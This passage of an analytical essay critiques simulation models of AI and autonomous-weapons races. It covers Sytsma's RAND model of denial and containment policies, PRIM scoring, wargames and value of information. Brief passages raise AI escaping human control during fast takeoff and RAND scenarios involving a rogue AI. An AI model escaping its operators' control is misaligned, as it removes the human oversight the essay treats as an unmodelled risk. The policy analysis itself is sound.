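Wilmes acknowledges that many of the ranges are guesses. Some rest on data about real countries' economies and defence budgets, but the delays, staffing needs and errors of perception are estimates. Wilmes adjusted the technology curves until they looked right. The most doubtful range is probably the one for the share of the military budget spent on autonomous systems, which runs from 0.1 to 90 percent. In half of the runs, A starts by spending more than 45 percent of its military budget on them. That share is one of the inputs associated with races, so a narrower range could change how often races happen. In a test that combined only extreme values (half the usual minimum or twice the usual maximum), 75 percent of runs were races.

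The simulated nations have no diplomacy, trade or allies, so B can respond to a threat only by arming. That limitation affects how to read the most consistent finding, that quick reactions lead to races, which appears in both PRIM's box and the averages. Wilmes suggests that a third party could ease tensions so that both sides take longer to respond. This advice is sensible, but the model doesn't include war, so it can't show the danger of responding too slowly.

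In the simulation, denial is free and never fails. Real denial is imperfect, and Wilmes mentions Dutch chips that turned up in Iranian drones used by Russia in Ukraine. If combined denial worked in only half of the runs and had no effect in the rest, A would win about 62 percent of all runs instead of 85 percent, before counting any costs.

The treatment of ethics is the weakest part. A has "higher ethical standards", which in the model means it needs more operators and trains its staff for longer. B often wins when A needs many operators, and both the thesis and the article suggest that A might have to consider accepting less human control. But the model includes only the drawbacks of human control. Its weapons never attack the wrong target or start a war by mistake, so A gains nothing from having people in charge.

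## When do denial and containment fail in a simulated race to artificial general intelligence?

Denial works well in Wilmes's simulation partly because it costs nothing and never fails. Sytsma's RAND model simulates milder versions in a race to AGI between two economies, a leader and a follower. The follower uses them to try to stop the leader from becoming 100 times richer. Denial usually fails when being ahead in AI makes the lead grow. It works much more often when a technological lead would fade on its own.

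### Three gaps that feed each other

The model tracks the gaps between the two economies. The technology gap, x, is how much better the leader's AI is. The deployment gap, z, is how much more widely the leader uses AI in its economy. The hardware gap, h, is how much more chip, data-centre and power capacity the leader has. All are natural logarithms, so 0 means the two are level, 1 means the leader is about 2.7 times ahead, and 4.6 means about 100 times. If investment adjusts quickly, the income gap, y, is x + z, or x + h when the leader has too little hardware to deploy all the AI it wants.

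Once any head start is over, the gaps change each year by:

- Technology: λx × x + β × (z or h, whichever is smaller)
- Deployment: ρ × x + λz × z − τ × (z − h), where the last term applies only if z is larger than h
- Hardware: μ × y + λh × h

Each λ is the rate at which a gap grows or shrinks by itself. λz and λh are always negative, so leads in deployment and hardware decay unless something else sustains them. λx can be negative or positive. At −0.14, a lead in technology would halve about every five years. Above zero, the lead grows by itself, which Sytsma calls an intelligence explosion.

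The other parameters describe how the gaps affect one another. β is how much the leader learns from using AI widely, ρ is how strongly better technology leads to wider use, μ is how strongly extra income increases hardware, and τ is how strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment.

When hardware is plentiful, the lead grows without limit if:

βρ > λxλz

The left side is the strength of a loop in which use improves the technology and better technology leads to more use. The right side is the strength of the forces that erode the lead. If λx is positive, the right side is negative, and any loop is enough for the lead to grow. If λx is negative, the lead grows only if the loop is stronger than the erosion.

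When hardware is scarce and investment adjusts quickly, the condition becomes:

βμ > λx(λh + μ)

Now the loop runs through money. The leader spends its extra income on hardware, deploys more AI, learns from it and earns more.

In one of Sytsma's illustrations, whether the lead grows depends on the supply of hardware. All three λs are −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. When hardware is plentiful, the loop is much stronger than the erosion (0.08 against 0.0225) and the lead grows. When hardware is scarce, the loop is weaker than the erosion (0.01 against 0.015) and the lead fades over decades. But if the leader put twice as much of its extra income into hardware, the loop would again be stronger (0.02 against 0.0075). A shortage that protects the follower at first can end up protecting the leader, because the leader can better afford to build more hardware.

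### Four thousand races

The computer drew each input evenly from its range, independently of the others. These are the most important ranges:

| Input | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| λx, technology | −0.30 to 0.50 | How fast research becomes obsolete (lower limit); estimates of AI automating AI research (upper limit) |
| λz, deployment | −0.36 to −0.09 | The spread of smartphones |
| λh, hardware | −0.37 to −0.10 | Building times for chip plants and data centres |
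| μ, income into hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 | From today's cloud spending to wartime mobilisation |
| β and ρ, learning and use | 0 to 1 | No precedent |

The upper limit for λx determines how strong an explosion can be. Sytsma starts from the recent pace of AI software, which doubles in efficiency about every six months, or 1.4 log units a year. If automated research quadruples this pace, half of software progress counts towards x, and a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader, then the leader gains an extra 0.5 × 0.25 × 3 × 1.4 = 0.53 a year, which Sytsma rounds down to 0.50. The speed-up could plausibly be three to six times, which would put the limit between 0.35 and 0.88.

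This calculation also doesn't match the model. It gives a fixed amount to add to the gap each year, but λx multiplies the gap, so growth accelerates as the gap widens. Starting from a technology gap of 1, reaching a hundredfold lead takes about seven years if the gap grows by 0.5 a year, but only about three with a λx of 0.5. The fastest explosions in the simulation are therefore probably too fast, even on Sytsma's own assumptions.

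Each run begins with a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, during which the leader gains in all three areas for reasons outside the model. Investment adjusts quickly in half the runs and slowly in the rest. A run counts as extreme if the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's within 20 years. To reach that ratio from parity, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year. A leader with 100 times the follower's income that put a tenth of it into hardware would spend ten times the follower's entire income.

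Of the 4,000 runs, 2,024 were extreme, or 51 percent. The table averages the runs with fast and slow investment.

| Head start | Lead fades | Lead grows, but stays below 100-fold | Lead reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 22% | 36% | 42% |
| 6 months | 21% | 30% | 49% |
| 12 months | 20% | 29% | 51% |
| 24 months | 21% | 19% | 60% |

A longer head start hardly changes whether the lead fades, but it turns slow divergence into extreme divergence. Slow investment has roughly the opposite effect, reducing the share of runs that reach extreme divergence from 54 to 47 percent.

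The seemingly arbitrary hundredfold threshold makes little difference to the results. Lowering it to fiftyfold would add only about one percentage point to the share of runs counted as failures, because few runs end near it. In the runs where the lead grows but stays below 100-fold, the leader is on average only about 30 percent richer after 20 years. A government might reasonably call a tenfold gap a failure too, so a tenfold threshold would better test whether the choice matters.

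Self-feeding technology was present in 1,942 of the extreme runs. Another 80 came from the loop between income and hardware, and just two from the loop between learning and use. Sytsma attributes the last figure partly to the narrow set of conditions that this loop needs. The required inequality is easy to satisfy, since βρ exceeds λxλz in about 86 percent of the runs where λx is negative, given the sampled ranges. The conditions are narrow because the leader must also avoid running short of hardware. Once it runs short, growth depends on how much hardware it can buy.

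Of the two main routes to a hundredfold gap, the one with self-feeding technology is faster. In a summary of the work for a RAND newsletter on the geopolitics of AGI, Sytsma gives a median of about 10 years with the technology, and as little as three years in some runs. Without it, the median is about 14.5 years.

### Denial and containment

Sytsma then restarted the 2,024 extreme runs from the moment when the leader first became five times as rich, and let the follower respond for the rest of the 20 years.

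"Full-stack denial" represents tight controls on advanced chips and restrictions on supply chains and construction. Its medium version cuts β and μ by 20 percent, raises τ by 40 percent, and lowers λx by 0.04 and λh by 0.02. "Ecosystem containment" represents technical standards, procurement rules and similar measures that keep the leader's AI out of other markets. Its medium version cuts β by 10 percent and ρ by 20 percent, and lowers λz by 0.02. For both policies, the changes are half as large in the weak version and 1.5 times as large in the strong version.

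| Policy | Averted, self-feeding technology | Averted, other runs | Delay, self-feeding technology | Delay, other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% | 0.4 years | 2.6 years |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% | 0.9 years | 4.9 years |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% | 1.3 years | 6.9 years |
| Weak containment | 0.3% | 9.6% | 0.0 years | 0.4 years |
| Medium containment | 0.6% | 14.5% | 0.0 years | 0.8 years |
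| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% | 0.1 years | 1.3 years |

The delays are averages for the runs that still reached a hundredfold gap. There are only about 80 "other runs", so chance could move the 67.5 percent by about five points either way, which is far less than the difference between 67.5 and 6.2 percent.

Sytsma attributes denial's poor results against self-feeding technology to the policies acting mostly downstream, on deployment and hardware, while the technology keeps improving itself. This is true of containment, but denial does act on the technology directly, though only slightly. Medium denial lowers λx by 0.04, so it can make λx negative only if λx started below 0.04, which is 8 percent of the positive range. A leader with a λx of 0.3 still has 0.26. If its technology gap were the only thing growing, the gap would take about 4.0 years instead of 3.5 to grow from fivefold to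 hundredfold.

So the result depends heavily on how much a real policy could lower λx, and nobody has measured that. Bringing λx down to zero across half of its positive range would take a cut of 0.25, more than six times the cut from medium denial. Perhaps no export control could lower λx that much, but we can't find out from the simulation because the size of the cut is an assumed input.

Containment does badly in the other runs because nearly all of them depend on the loop between income and hardware, and the condition for that loop, βμ > λx(λh + μ), contains neither ρ nor λz. Containment's changes to ρ and λz therefore hardly matter once hardware is scarce, which leaves only its 10 percent cut in learning. Denial, by contrast, weakens every part of the loop. The comparison still isn't quite fair, because the two packages may differ greatly in cost and difficulty, and the model doesn't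 include the cost of either.

"Averted" means only that the gap stayed below 100-fold until year 20. In an invented run with scarce hardware and fast investment (λx is −0.05, λh is −0.12, β is 0.9 and μ is 0.09), the income gap, growing at its long-run rate, would go from fivefold to 100-fold in about 4.3 years without a policy, 4.6 years with medium containment and 7.1 years with medium denial. If the gap reached fivefold in year 14, medium denial would count as a success, although the leader would be 100 times richer than the follower about a year after the simulation ended. Some of the successes in the table are clearly stronger than this, since medium denial kept the final gap below 50-fold in 60 percent of the runs without self-feeding technology. But even a 40-fold gap would leave the follower far behind, and it could still be growing.

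Every policy in the simulation belongs to the follower, so the results don't apply to American controls on chip exports to China if the United States is the leader. Sytsma comes close to applying them anyway, suggesting that controls on frontier capabilities may be necessary but not sufficient, because China could gain an advantage by deploying AI widely and building infrastructure. That may be right, but the simulation doesn't test it. A leader's controls would work in the opposite direction, for instance by slowing the decay of its hardware lead, and they would fail if the lead faded anyway. Testing them would require new runs with a new definition of failure.

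The simulated policies are closer to what China might do to the United States, or what the United States might do if it fell behind. Even then, the follower has to find something the leader needs and can't get elsewhere, at a time when the leader is already five times as rich.

### Does acting early matter more than acting forcefully?

Sytsma also varied the size of the gap at which the follower responds, and concluded that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. A small gap feeds less growth than a large one, so the same policy has less to overcome. In the newsletter, Sytsma warns that a policy that works when the leader is twice as rich as the follower may fail when the leader is five or ten times as rich.

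The results for self-feeding technology support this. Even if the follower acts at the smallest gaps, strong denial averts only about 25 percent of the extreme outcomes. That share falls quickly as the gap widens, to 11.5 percent at a fivefold gap.

The other runs give weaker support to the rule that "early beats strong". In those runs, strong denial works about equally well across the earlier starting points, while weak and medium denial become less effective with delay. At a fivefold gap, going from weak to strong denial raises the share averted from 30 to 93 percent. Strength seems to matter at least as much as timing in these runs, so the rule is too broad for a government that doesn't know which kind of race it is in.

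The test also leaves out the harm from acting early when no action was needed, because it uses only runs that would otherwise have ended in a hundredfold gap. In the full set of 4,000 runs, the lead faded without any policy about a fifth of the time. A follower that acts on a small gap will therefore sometimes provoke a richer rival over a lead that would have disappeared anyway.

### Scoring a box by hand

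Sytsma sorted the runs by mechanism and didn't use PRIM, but the published counts are enough to score a box with the single limit "λx above zero".

The box is very good for one that limits a single input, requiring only that λx be positive. Positive values make up five-eighths of the range for λx, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should fall inside the box. It contains 1,942 of the 2,024 extreme runs, a coverage of 0.96. Its density, the share of runs inside it that are extreme, is about 0.78, compared with 0.51 across all runs.

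PRIM could probably improve on this box. The box's limit is at λx = 0 because the theory changes there, but the policy may not start to fail at that value. About 560 runs inside the box never reached a hundredfold gap, and presumably many of them had a λx only just above zero. PRIM could raise the limit, and might add a condition on the length of the head start.

The same box can also describe the failures of medium denial. Medium denial fails in about 1,822 of the 1,942 extreme runs with self-feeding technology, and in about 27 of the other 82.

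| Failing runs | Runs searched | Base rate | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hundredfold gap, no policy | All 4,000 | 0.51 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Hundredfold gap despite medium denial | The 2,024 that are extreme without a policy | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Hundredfold gap despite medium denial | All 4,000 | 0.46 | 0.99 | 0.73 |

Among the 2,024 extreme runs, knowing that λx is positive barely helps predict whether denial fails, although denial succeeds ten times as often when λx is not positive. The box defined by positive λx has a coverage of 0.99 and a density of 0.94, but denial fails in 91 percent of all the extreme runs, so being in the box raises the expected failure rate by only three points.

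The last row counts the same failures among all 4,000 runs, assuming that denial never makes a harmless run extreme. Density drops to 0.73, but failures are now 1.6 times as common in the box as in the runs overall. The middle row applies if the follower somehow knows it is heading for a hundredfold gap; otherwise, the last row applies.

### How the ranges decide the scores

The middle row looks uninformative because 96 percent of its runs have self-feeding technology. If only half did, and denial failed at the same rates as before in runs with and without it, the base rate would fall from 0.91 to about 0.63 and coverage from 0.99 to about 0.74, while density would stay at 0.94. The box would then be useful, even though nothing about denial or the technology had changed.

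The claim that an intelligence explosion is behind 96 percent of extreme outcomes has the same weakness. In the original sample, about 78 percent of runs with self-feeding technology became extreme, compared with about 5 percent of the others. If only one run in ten had self-feeding technology and these rates held, extreme outcomes would fall from 51 to about 13 percent of all runs, and the share of these involving an explosion would fall from 96 to about 61 percent. For someone who thinks explosions are unlikely, the hardware loop is therefore a much greater concern than the published counts suggest.

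Density held steady in these examples only because the mix of runs inside the box stayed the same. A threefold speed-up would justify lowering the top of the range for λx from 0.50 to 0.35, which would reduce the share of runs in the box from 63 to 54 percent. Density would probably fall too, because the change would remove the fastest explosions from the mix.

Water planners have run into this problem with real policies. *Can Exploratory Modeling of Water Scarcity Vulnerabilities and Robustness Be Scenario Neutral?* (2020) compares four ways of sampling future conditions in the Colorado River Basin, where hundreds of rights holders share a limited supply. One sample centres on recent history, one uses climate projections, one uses reconstructions of the distant past, and the last spreads evenly across the range of the other three. The choice of sample changed which factors mattered most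 and how the rights holders ranked by robustness. Drawing every input evenly and independently is therefore also an assumption, even though it may look neutral.

In Sytsma's model, the assumption that the parameters are independent could affect the results as much as the ranges chosen for them. A country in which AI rapidly improves AI would probably also learn a lot from deploying it and invest heavily in chips, so high values of λx, β and μ might well occur together. In the simulation, that combination is no more likely than any other. The remedy is to report how often a policy fails inside the box and outside it, and then to recalculate the totals for several mixtures of runs. Medium denial fails in 94 percent of runs inside the box and 33 percent outside it, and readers can weight these rates by how likely they think an explosion is.

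### Intent, control and a crowded input

λx is doing two jobs in this model. When it is negative, it measures how quickly rivals copy the leader, and when it is positive, it measures how strongly AI improves itself. A world where both forces are strong and a world where both are weak could each have a λx near zero. A search can't tell them apart, even though copying and self-improvement call for different policies. Separate inputs for lead persistence and takeoff speed would fix this without making the model much larger.

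The equations are also linear, so nothing slows a growing gap. Sytsma notes that if followers tried harder as they fell further behind, fewer leads would grow, and those that did would level off at a very large size. The model leaves out allies that could help a follower catch up and institutions that adapt.

The model leaves out the rival's intent. Sytsma deliberately separates the capacity to dominate from the wish to do so, which is reasonable in a study of economics, but it means that neither a frightened leader nor an ambitious one reacts to denial. A real leader might retaliate, or spend a larger share of its income on hardware, which would raise μ and undo some of denial's effect. The model could easily include intent by letting μ rise after the follower acts, by an amount that depends on the leader's hostility.

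The simulation also leaves out loss of control, since Sytsma assumes that AGI does what its operators want. This matters most in the runs with the highest λx, where AI improves fastest and people have the least time to check it. The simulation records those runs as the leader's greatest successes. If the AI escaped control in some of them, both sides would lose, and slowing the leader by even a year could benefit both far more than the table of averted outcomes suggests.

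## How far can a map of policy failures be trusted?

A search for failing conditions covers only the futures that the model can produce, however good the ranges and sampling are. Sytsma could try every value of every input and never see an AI escape human control, because none of the model's equations allows for it.

### When the equations are wrong

Doubt about the equations themselves, as opposed to the numbers in them, is called structural uncertainty. A small example shows how much it can matter. Suppose two countries differ only in technology. The gap starts at 1 on Sytsma's logarithmic scale, or about 2.7-fold, and feeds its own growth at a rate λ. In Sytsma's equations, nothing slows it down:

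Yearly change = λ × gap

But followers may try harder as they fall behind, a possibility that Sytsma raises. One simple way to include this is to make growth stop at some maximum gap, K:

Yearly change = λ × gap × (1 − gap/K)

The table gives the λ at which the gap reaches tenfold or hundredfold within 20 years.

| How the gap grows | Tenfold | Hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| Without limit | λ above 0.04 | λ above 0.08 |
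| Levels off at about 400-fold (K = 6) | λ above 0.06 | λ above 0.14 |
| Levels off at about 55-fold (K = 4) | λ above 0.07 | never |

An analyst who had only the first equation could run it a million times, with λ anywhere from −0.30 to 0.50, and conclude that almost any positive λ leads to a hundredfold gap. But if the third row is closer to the truth, a hundredfold gap never happens.

The best reply is to repeat the search with several models and keep the conditions that recur. In the table, a λ above about 0.07 leads to a tenfold gap in every row, so that finding doesn't depend on which equation is right, though the finding about hundredfold gaps does. *Radicalization under deep uncertainty* (2014) applies this approach to another security problem, how activism can end in terrorism.

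Analysts can also pool the runs from all the models and record each model's name as an input. If PRIM includes the name among the conditions for failure, whether the policy fails depends on which model is right. Comparing the models may then suggest another assumption to vary, such as how well competitors can watch each other. A difference in that assumption probably explains why Roussel and colleagues' model and Fudenberg and Koh's give different results about rivalry.

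Agreement between models is weak evidence when they share an assumption. Wilmes, Sytsma and the three small game-theoretic models all have two competitors. Even if they agreed that a pact between two countries would hold, we would know nothing about a third country that stayed outside it.

The 2026 forum proposal for exploratory modelling in AI governance suggests building an open-source model that think tanks could adapt to test their own policies on tens of thousands of futures, or setting up a consultancy to adapt it for them. It also warns that if they all built on the same model, they would share its blind spots and fail together. Think tanks that work separately make different mistakes, so one may be prepared for a shock that surprises another. Suppose each of five institutes has a 20 percent chance of overlooking some danger. The chance that all five overlook it is about 0.03 percent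 if their mistakes are independent, but could be as high as 20 percent if they all rely on one model.

The proposal's author thinks the benefits outweigh this risk and that the institutes could reduce it by coordinating. That seems right for now, when hardly anyone has a model. But a funder who pays for one model should also pay a separate team to build a second with different equations.

### Rivals that adapt

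The proposal also raises the concern that AI companies could use an open model to predict what think tanks will do and outmanoeuvre them. States can do the same to each other. A policy changes the rival's behaviour, so a range that was reasonable before the policy may be wrong afterwards.

In an invented run of Sytsma's model, hardware is scarce and investment adjusts quickly (λx is −0.05, λh is −0.12, β is 0.9 and μ is 0.05). At its long-run growth rate, the income gap takes 6.9 years to widen from fivefold to hundredfold. Medium denial by the follower stretches this to 14.1 years. But if the leader reacts by doubling the share of its extra income that it puts into hardware, the time drops to 6.4 years, and the follower would have done better without denial.

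An increase of about 84 percent is enough to cancel the policy's effect in this run. If analysts made the leader's reaction an input, they could use PRIM to look for a similar limit across thousands of runs.

Experiments can suggest which rules a simulation should include. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of anonymous players ran rival technology companies and chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds, and ten on average. Whoever made the most development steps won. Players turned to unsafe development when they fell behind. If governments behave the same way, a policy that succeeds in widening a lead could make the rival more reckless. A simulation should include the rule that falling behind leads to unsafe development, even though volunteers in a short game are a poor substitute for a government.

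Some rivals don't follow any simple rule. *Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a game in which an AI agent played China in a cyber campaign against the United States. The agent targeted the contractors who move supplies for the American military. While the American side kept defending a broad range of targets, the agent switched to the logistics software that nobody was defending, including the data used to forecast demand and schedule cargo.

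Against a rival like this, it would be better to have the computer look for the most damaging response in each run. This tests the policy against the worst case, so a policy that passes is robust to any response the model allows. Real governments make mistakes and have other priorities, so a policy that fails may still be worth trying.

### Who decides what counts as failure?

People who disagree about a policy often disagree about what problem it should solve. *Engaging Multiple Worldviews With Quantitative Decision Support* (Lempert and Turner, 2020) points out that most quantitative tools are poorly suited to such disputes because they compare options within a single framing of the problem.

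*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which participants advised the president after China launched a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. Given the same scenario, participants who worried more about falling behind China wanted to hinder its progress or speed up America's, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. If an analyst defined failure as losing the lead, the resulting map would be of little use to the second group.

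Searching at several thresholds shows how much the disagreement matters. In the first row of the table above, raising the threshold from tenfold to hundredfold moves the limit on λ from 0.04 to 0.08. That is a small change in a range 0.8 wide, so people who disagree about how large a gap is tolerable could accept almost the same box. In the third row, no failures remain at the hundredfold threshold.

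The choice of measure, such as the chance of winning or the chance of catastrophe in Roussel and colleagues' model, usually matters more than the choice of threshold, and setting a threshold on one measure can't settle which measure to use. Analysts should publish a separate map for each definition of failure, because a combined score would hide the disagreement between definitions in its weights.

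Governments also have a practical reason to agree on definitions early. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France worked through a simulated wave of AI-enabled cyberattacks. Because they had no agreed triggers for declaring a national crisis, the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it.

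### Does a choice need probabilities?

Many decision analysts think scenario discovery avoids the hardest question, which is how likely the failure conditions are. A government may know that export controls fail when leads are short and takeoff is fast, but it can't decide whether to adopt them without judging how likely that combination is. It should probably adopt them if the combination is very unlikely and do something else if it is likely. Refusing to estimate the probability doesn't help, since any choice implies a view about it.

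The best answer is to bring in probabilities after finding the box, and to ask which beliefs would reverse the choice. In the invented example used to explain PRIM, export controls failed in 60 percent of the runs with a short lead and fast takeoff, and in 6.7 percent of the rest. Suppose a negotiated slowdown would fail 30 percent of the time in both cases. If p is the probability of a short lead and fast takeoff, export controls fail less often when:

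0.60p + 0.067(1 − p) < 0.30, so p < 0.44

An adviser who thinks p is 10 percent and one who thinks it is 35 percent therefore don't need to agree on p, because both should prefer export controls. But if a failure of export controls would be twice as bad as a failure of the slowdown, the cut-off falls to about 16 percent, and the second adviser should prefer the slowdown instead.

Lempert (2014), in *Embedding some benefit-cost concepts into decision support processes with deep uncertainty*, recommends this kind of test for values as well as probabilities. Analysts would start with a wide range of ethical and factual views, find which combinations change the ranking of the options, and look for actions that do well under most combinations.

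This only partly answers the objection, because the 60 and 6.7 percent failure rates depend on how the analysts sampled the runs. They can weight the runs differently and check whether the 44 percent cut-off moves much, but they still have to choose some set of weights.

Comparisons between policies may depend less on the choice of scenarios than failure rates do. In a case study, *Impact of scenario selection on robustness* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2020) found that the choice of scenarios significantly affected how robust each option looked, but only slightly affected how the options ranked. One case can't establish a general rule, but it is a reason to trust "policy A fails less often than policy B" more than "policy A fails in 20 percent of futures".

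Others defend robustness as a goal even in the final choice. Ben-Gad, Ben-Haim and Peled (2019) studied how a country should divide its defence budget when it has little idea how likely war is or how it would end. They used info-gap theory, which measures how wrong an estimate can be before a plan stops being good enough. They concluded that under such uncertainty, a plan that stays good enough despite large errors is usually preferable to the one with the highest expected value. Their approach also favours some kinds of defence spending over others, so the decision rule affects what a country buys.

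### What wargames add

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* covers 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising, played between September 2020 and July 2024 for a total of almost 200 hours. Each team plays a government or a company, and each turn represents two years. In a turn, a team takes up to two policy actions that it invents and divides its research effort among AI projects. It can keep either secret. A facilitator decides what happens, often by rolling dice.

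In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked to stop the leader from getting the most advanced AI. Neither Wilmes nor Sytsma included such an attack, though a modeller could add one. Agreements to slow down or develop AI jointly were rare. When teams reached one, the facilitator could ask each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with a strong research programme defected. No team delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of safety concerns, although facilitators offered that choice in almost every game and many players knew the risks well.

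Some of the other findings partly reflect the game's design. Governments usually reacted too slowly, which is unsurprising because the designers set up the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. Players also tended to portray China as at least as careful about safety as the United States, but most of them were European or American, and many were less comfortable playing Chinese leaders than Western ones. The three facilitators helped design the game and co-wrote the article, and they filled in the standard record for only 17 of the 43 games.

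Forty-three games is also a small sample. Even if teams were willing to delay in 7 percent of games, the chance of seeing no delays in 43 independent games would be about 4 percent. These games weren't fully independent, since they shared facilitators and drew on similar groups of players. Because no team delayed, the games can't show what would persuade one to do so, and PRIM would have no cases of delay to work with.

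RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises are shorter and more numerous. In each one, 10 to 16 people spend two hours working through a crisis in two turns, often playing the president's senior national security advisers. Girven, who works on the exercises at RAND, counted 52 sessions across nine scenarios in about a year, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations.

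Predd and colleagues' findings came from six of these sessions. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four more, in which a cyberattack kills 26 people in Los Angeles and nobody knows who is responsible. Participants wanted to prepare for conflict with China if China was responsible and to work closely with China if a rogue AI was, but they saw no way to do both. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten sessions with 119 participants about an AI-generated virus that escapes and causes a pandemic. Participants debated whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them, and gave top priority to better biological surveillance.

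The sessions are useful for learning what officials argue about, but they are a weak test of policy. RAND prepares the scenario for both turns in advance, so no live opponent responds to the players' decisions. Of the 50 participants in the Robot Insurgency sessions, 33 were analysts rather than current or former officials. Smith and colleagues also made small changes to the scenario between sessions, and plan to wait for many more runs before judging which policies are best.

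Games and simulations would work better together. Modellers could turn surprising moves from games into reaction rules for a simulation, use it to search for the conditions under which a policy fails, and set the next game in those conditions. AI players like the one in *Red Kraken* could eventually play thousands of games, though analysts would then be studying an AI's portrayal of how China behaves.

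### Do discovered scenarios improve decisions?

Even an accurate map is useful only if it helps people choose. The most direct evidence on this comes from *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017), which asked people to recommend a plan for managing a fishery with several goals and a very uncertain future. One group used a decision tool built around scenarios, and the other used one built around forecasts. Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario group chose robust plans significantly more often, apparently because it paid more attention to the worst futures.

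This is encouraging, but not everyone would agree that the scenario group made better decisions. A decision analyst could object that its members gave too much weight to unlikely disasters. The experiment also compared scenarios only with forecasts, so it can't show whether scenarios found by an algorithm are better than ones that planners write themselves. And the task was to manage a fishery, which doesn't adapt to defeat the manager's plan as a competitor in AI might.

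*Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) looks more closely at scenario discovery itself. In two experiments, users liked the greater accuracy and simplicity from rotating the inputs, as PCA-PRIM does, but mainly when the combined inputs were similar in kind. Safety time minus lead time would probably meet that condition. Experts interviewed for the study found scenarios from qualitative methods easier to understand and more useful for deciding what to study. They thought scenarios from quantitative methods contained more relevant information and were more useful for weighing trade-offs and making choices. These findings are opinions about usefulness, which are weaker evidence than a demonstration that the scenarios led to better choices.

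*Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) applied RDM to a military problem, choosing a mix of air-launched weapons for the United States. It combined a fast model that assigns weapons to targets with a program that generated many thousands of possible 20-year series of military campaigns. The robustness of a mix depended on both what the military bought at the start and the rules for replacing weapons after each campaign. An AI competition policy may likewise depend on what a government does after its first surprise, which a model with one fixed policy per run would miss. The munitions study was a proof of concept, so it shows that RDM can handle a complicated defence problem, but not that it leads to better purchases.

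## Which facts about a rival would change the choice of policy?

A government can gather intelligence on a rival before choosing a policy, but a fact is worth gathering only if some possible answer would change the choice. A vulnerability map of a single policy isn't enough to identify those facts, because it leaves out what the government would do instead. Suppose the map shows that a policy fails when leads are short and takeoff is fast. Learning how long leads last and how fast takeoff will be may not change the choice if the alternatives do no better under those conditions.

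*Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (Straub, Betz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Switzerland's choice between three underground sites for nuclear waste. One criterion is the chance that erosion will expose the waste within a million years. Geologists should study the unknowns that could change which site is best, even though some of these may affect that chance less than other unknowns that would not change the choice.

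### Putting a value on a fact

The value of information is the expected gain from learning a fact before choosing a policy. Let L(a, x) be the loss from policy a if the world turns out to be x, and let E be the average over all the worlds the government thinks possible, weighted by their probabilities. A government that has to choose now picks the policy with the lowest average loss, min E[L(a, x)], where "min" means the lowest value over all the policies. *Value of Information* (2017), a statistics paper, defines the gain from waiting for an answer in three cases:

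- Perfect information about everything: min E[L(a, x)] − E[min L(a, x)]
- Perfect information about one input, i: min E[L(a, x)] − E[min E[L(a, x) | i]]
- Imperfect information, such as a report r: min E[L(a, x)] − E[min E[L(a, x) | r]]

The vertical bar means "given". Each formula is the loss from choosing now minus the average loss from choosing after learning the answer. The input i can also be a group of inputs that the government learns together. A report about an input cannot be worth more than perfect knowledge of that input, and the cost of getting the report is subtracted from its value.

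Perfect information never has negative value for a lone decision maker, a result that *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (2013) calls well known. Someone who learns a useless fact can ignore it. *Value-based distance between the information structures* (2019) shows that a fact that is useless to a lone decision maker can be valuable in a game against an opponent, because it can reveal what the opponent knows.

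### A worked example

Suppose a government can choose between pressing ahead, which fails only if takeoff is fast and the lead is short, and a mutual slowdown, which fails only if the rival is hostile. Fast takeoff, a short lead and a hostile rival are independent, and each has a probability of one half. Failure of either policy counts as a loss of 1.

Pressing ahead fails with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the slowdown fails with probability 0.5. The government therefore presses ahead and expects to lose 0.25.

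Now suppose the government can learn how fast takeoff will be. If takeoff will be slow, pressing ahead can't fail, so the government presses ahead as planned. If it will be fast, pressing ahead fails half the time, but so does the slowdown, so the government gains nothing by switching. The expected loss is still 0.25, so the information has no value. The same reasoning applies to the length of the lead.

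Learning both facts can change the government's choice. In a quarter of cases, it finds that takeoff is fast and the lead is short, so pressing ahead is certain to fail. It then switches to the slowdown, which fails half the time. This cuts its expected loss from 0.25 to 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, so learning both facts is worth 0.125.

Learning only what the rival wants is worth just as much. If the rival isn't hostile, the government chooses the slowdown and loses nothing. If it is hostile, the government presses ahead and loses 0.25 on average. The expected loss is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125.

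| What the government learns | Expected loss | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25 | – |
| Takeoff speed | 0.25 | 0 |
| Lead persistence | 0.25 | 0 |
| Takeoff speed and lead persistence | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Rival intent | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| All three | 0.125 | 0.125 |

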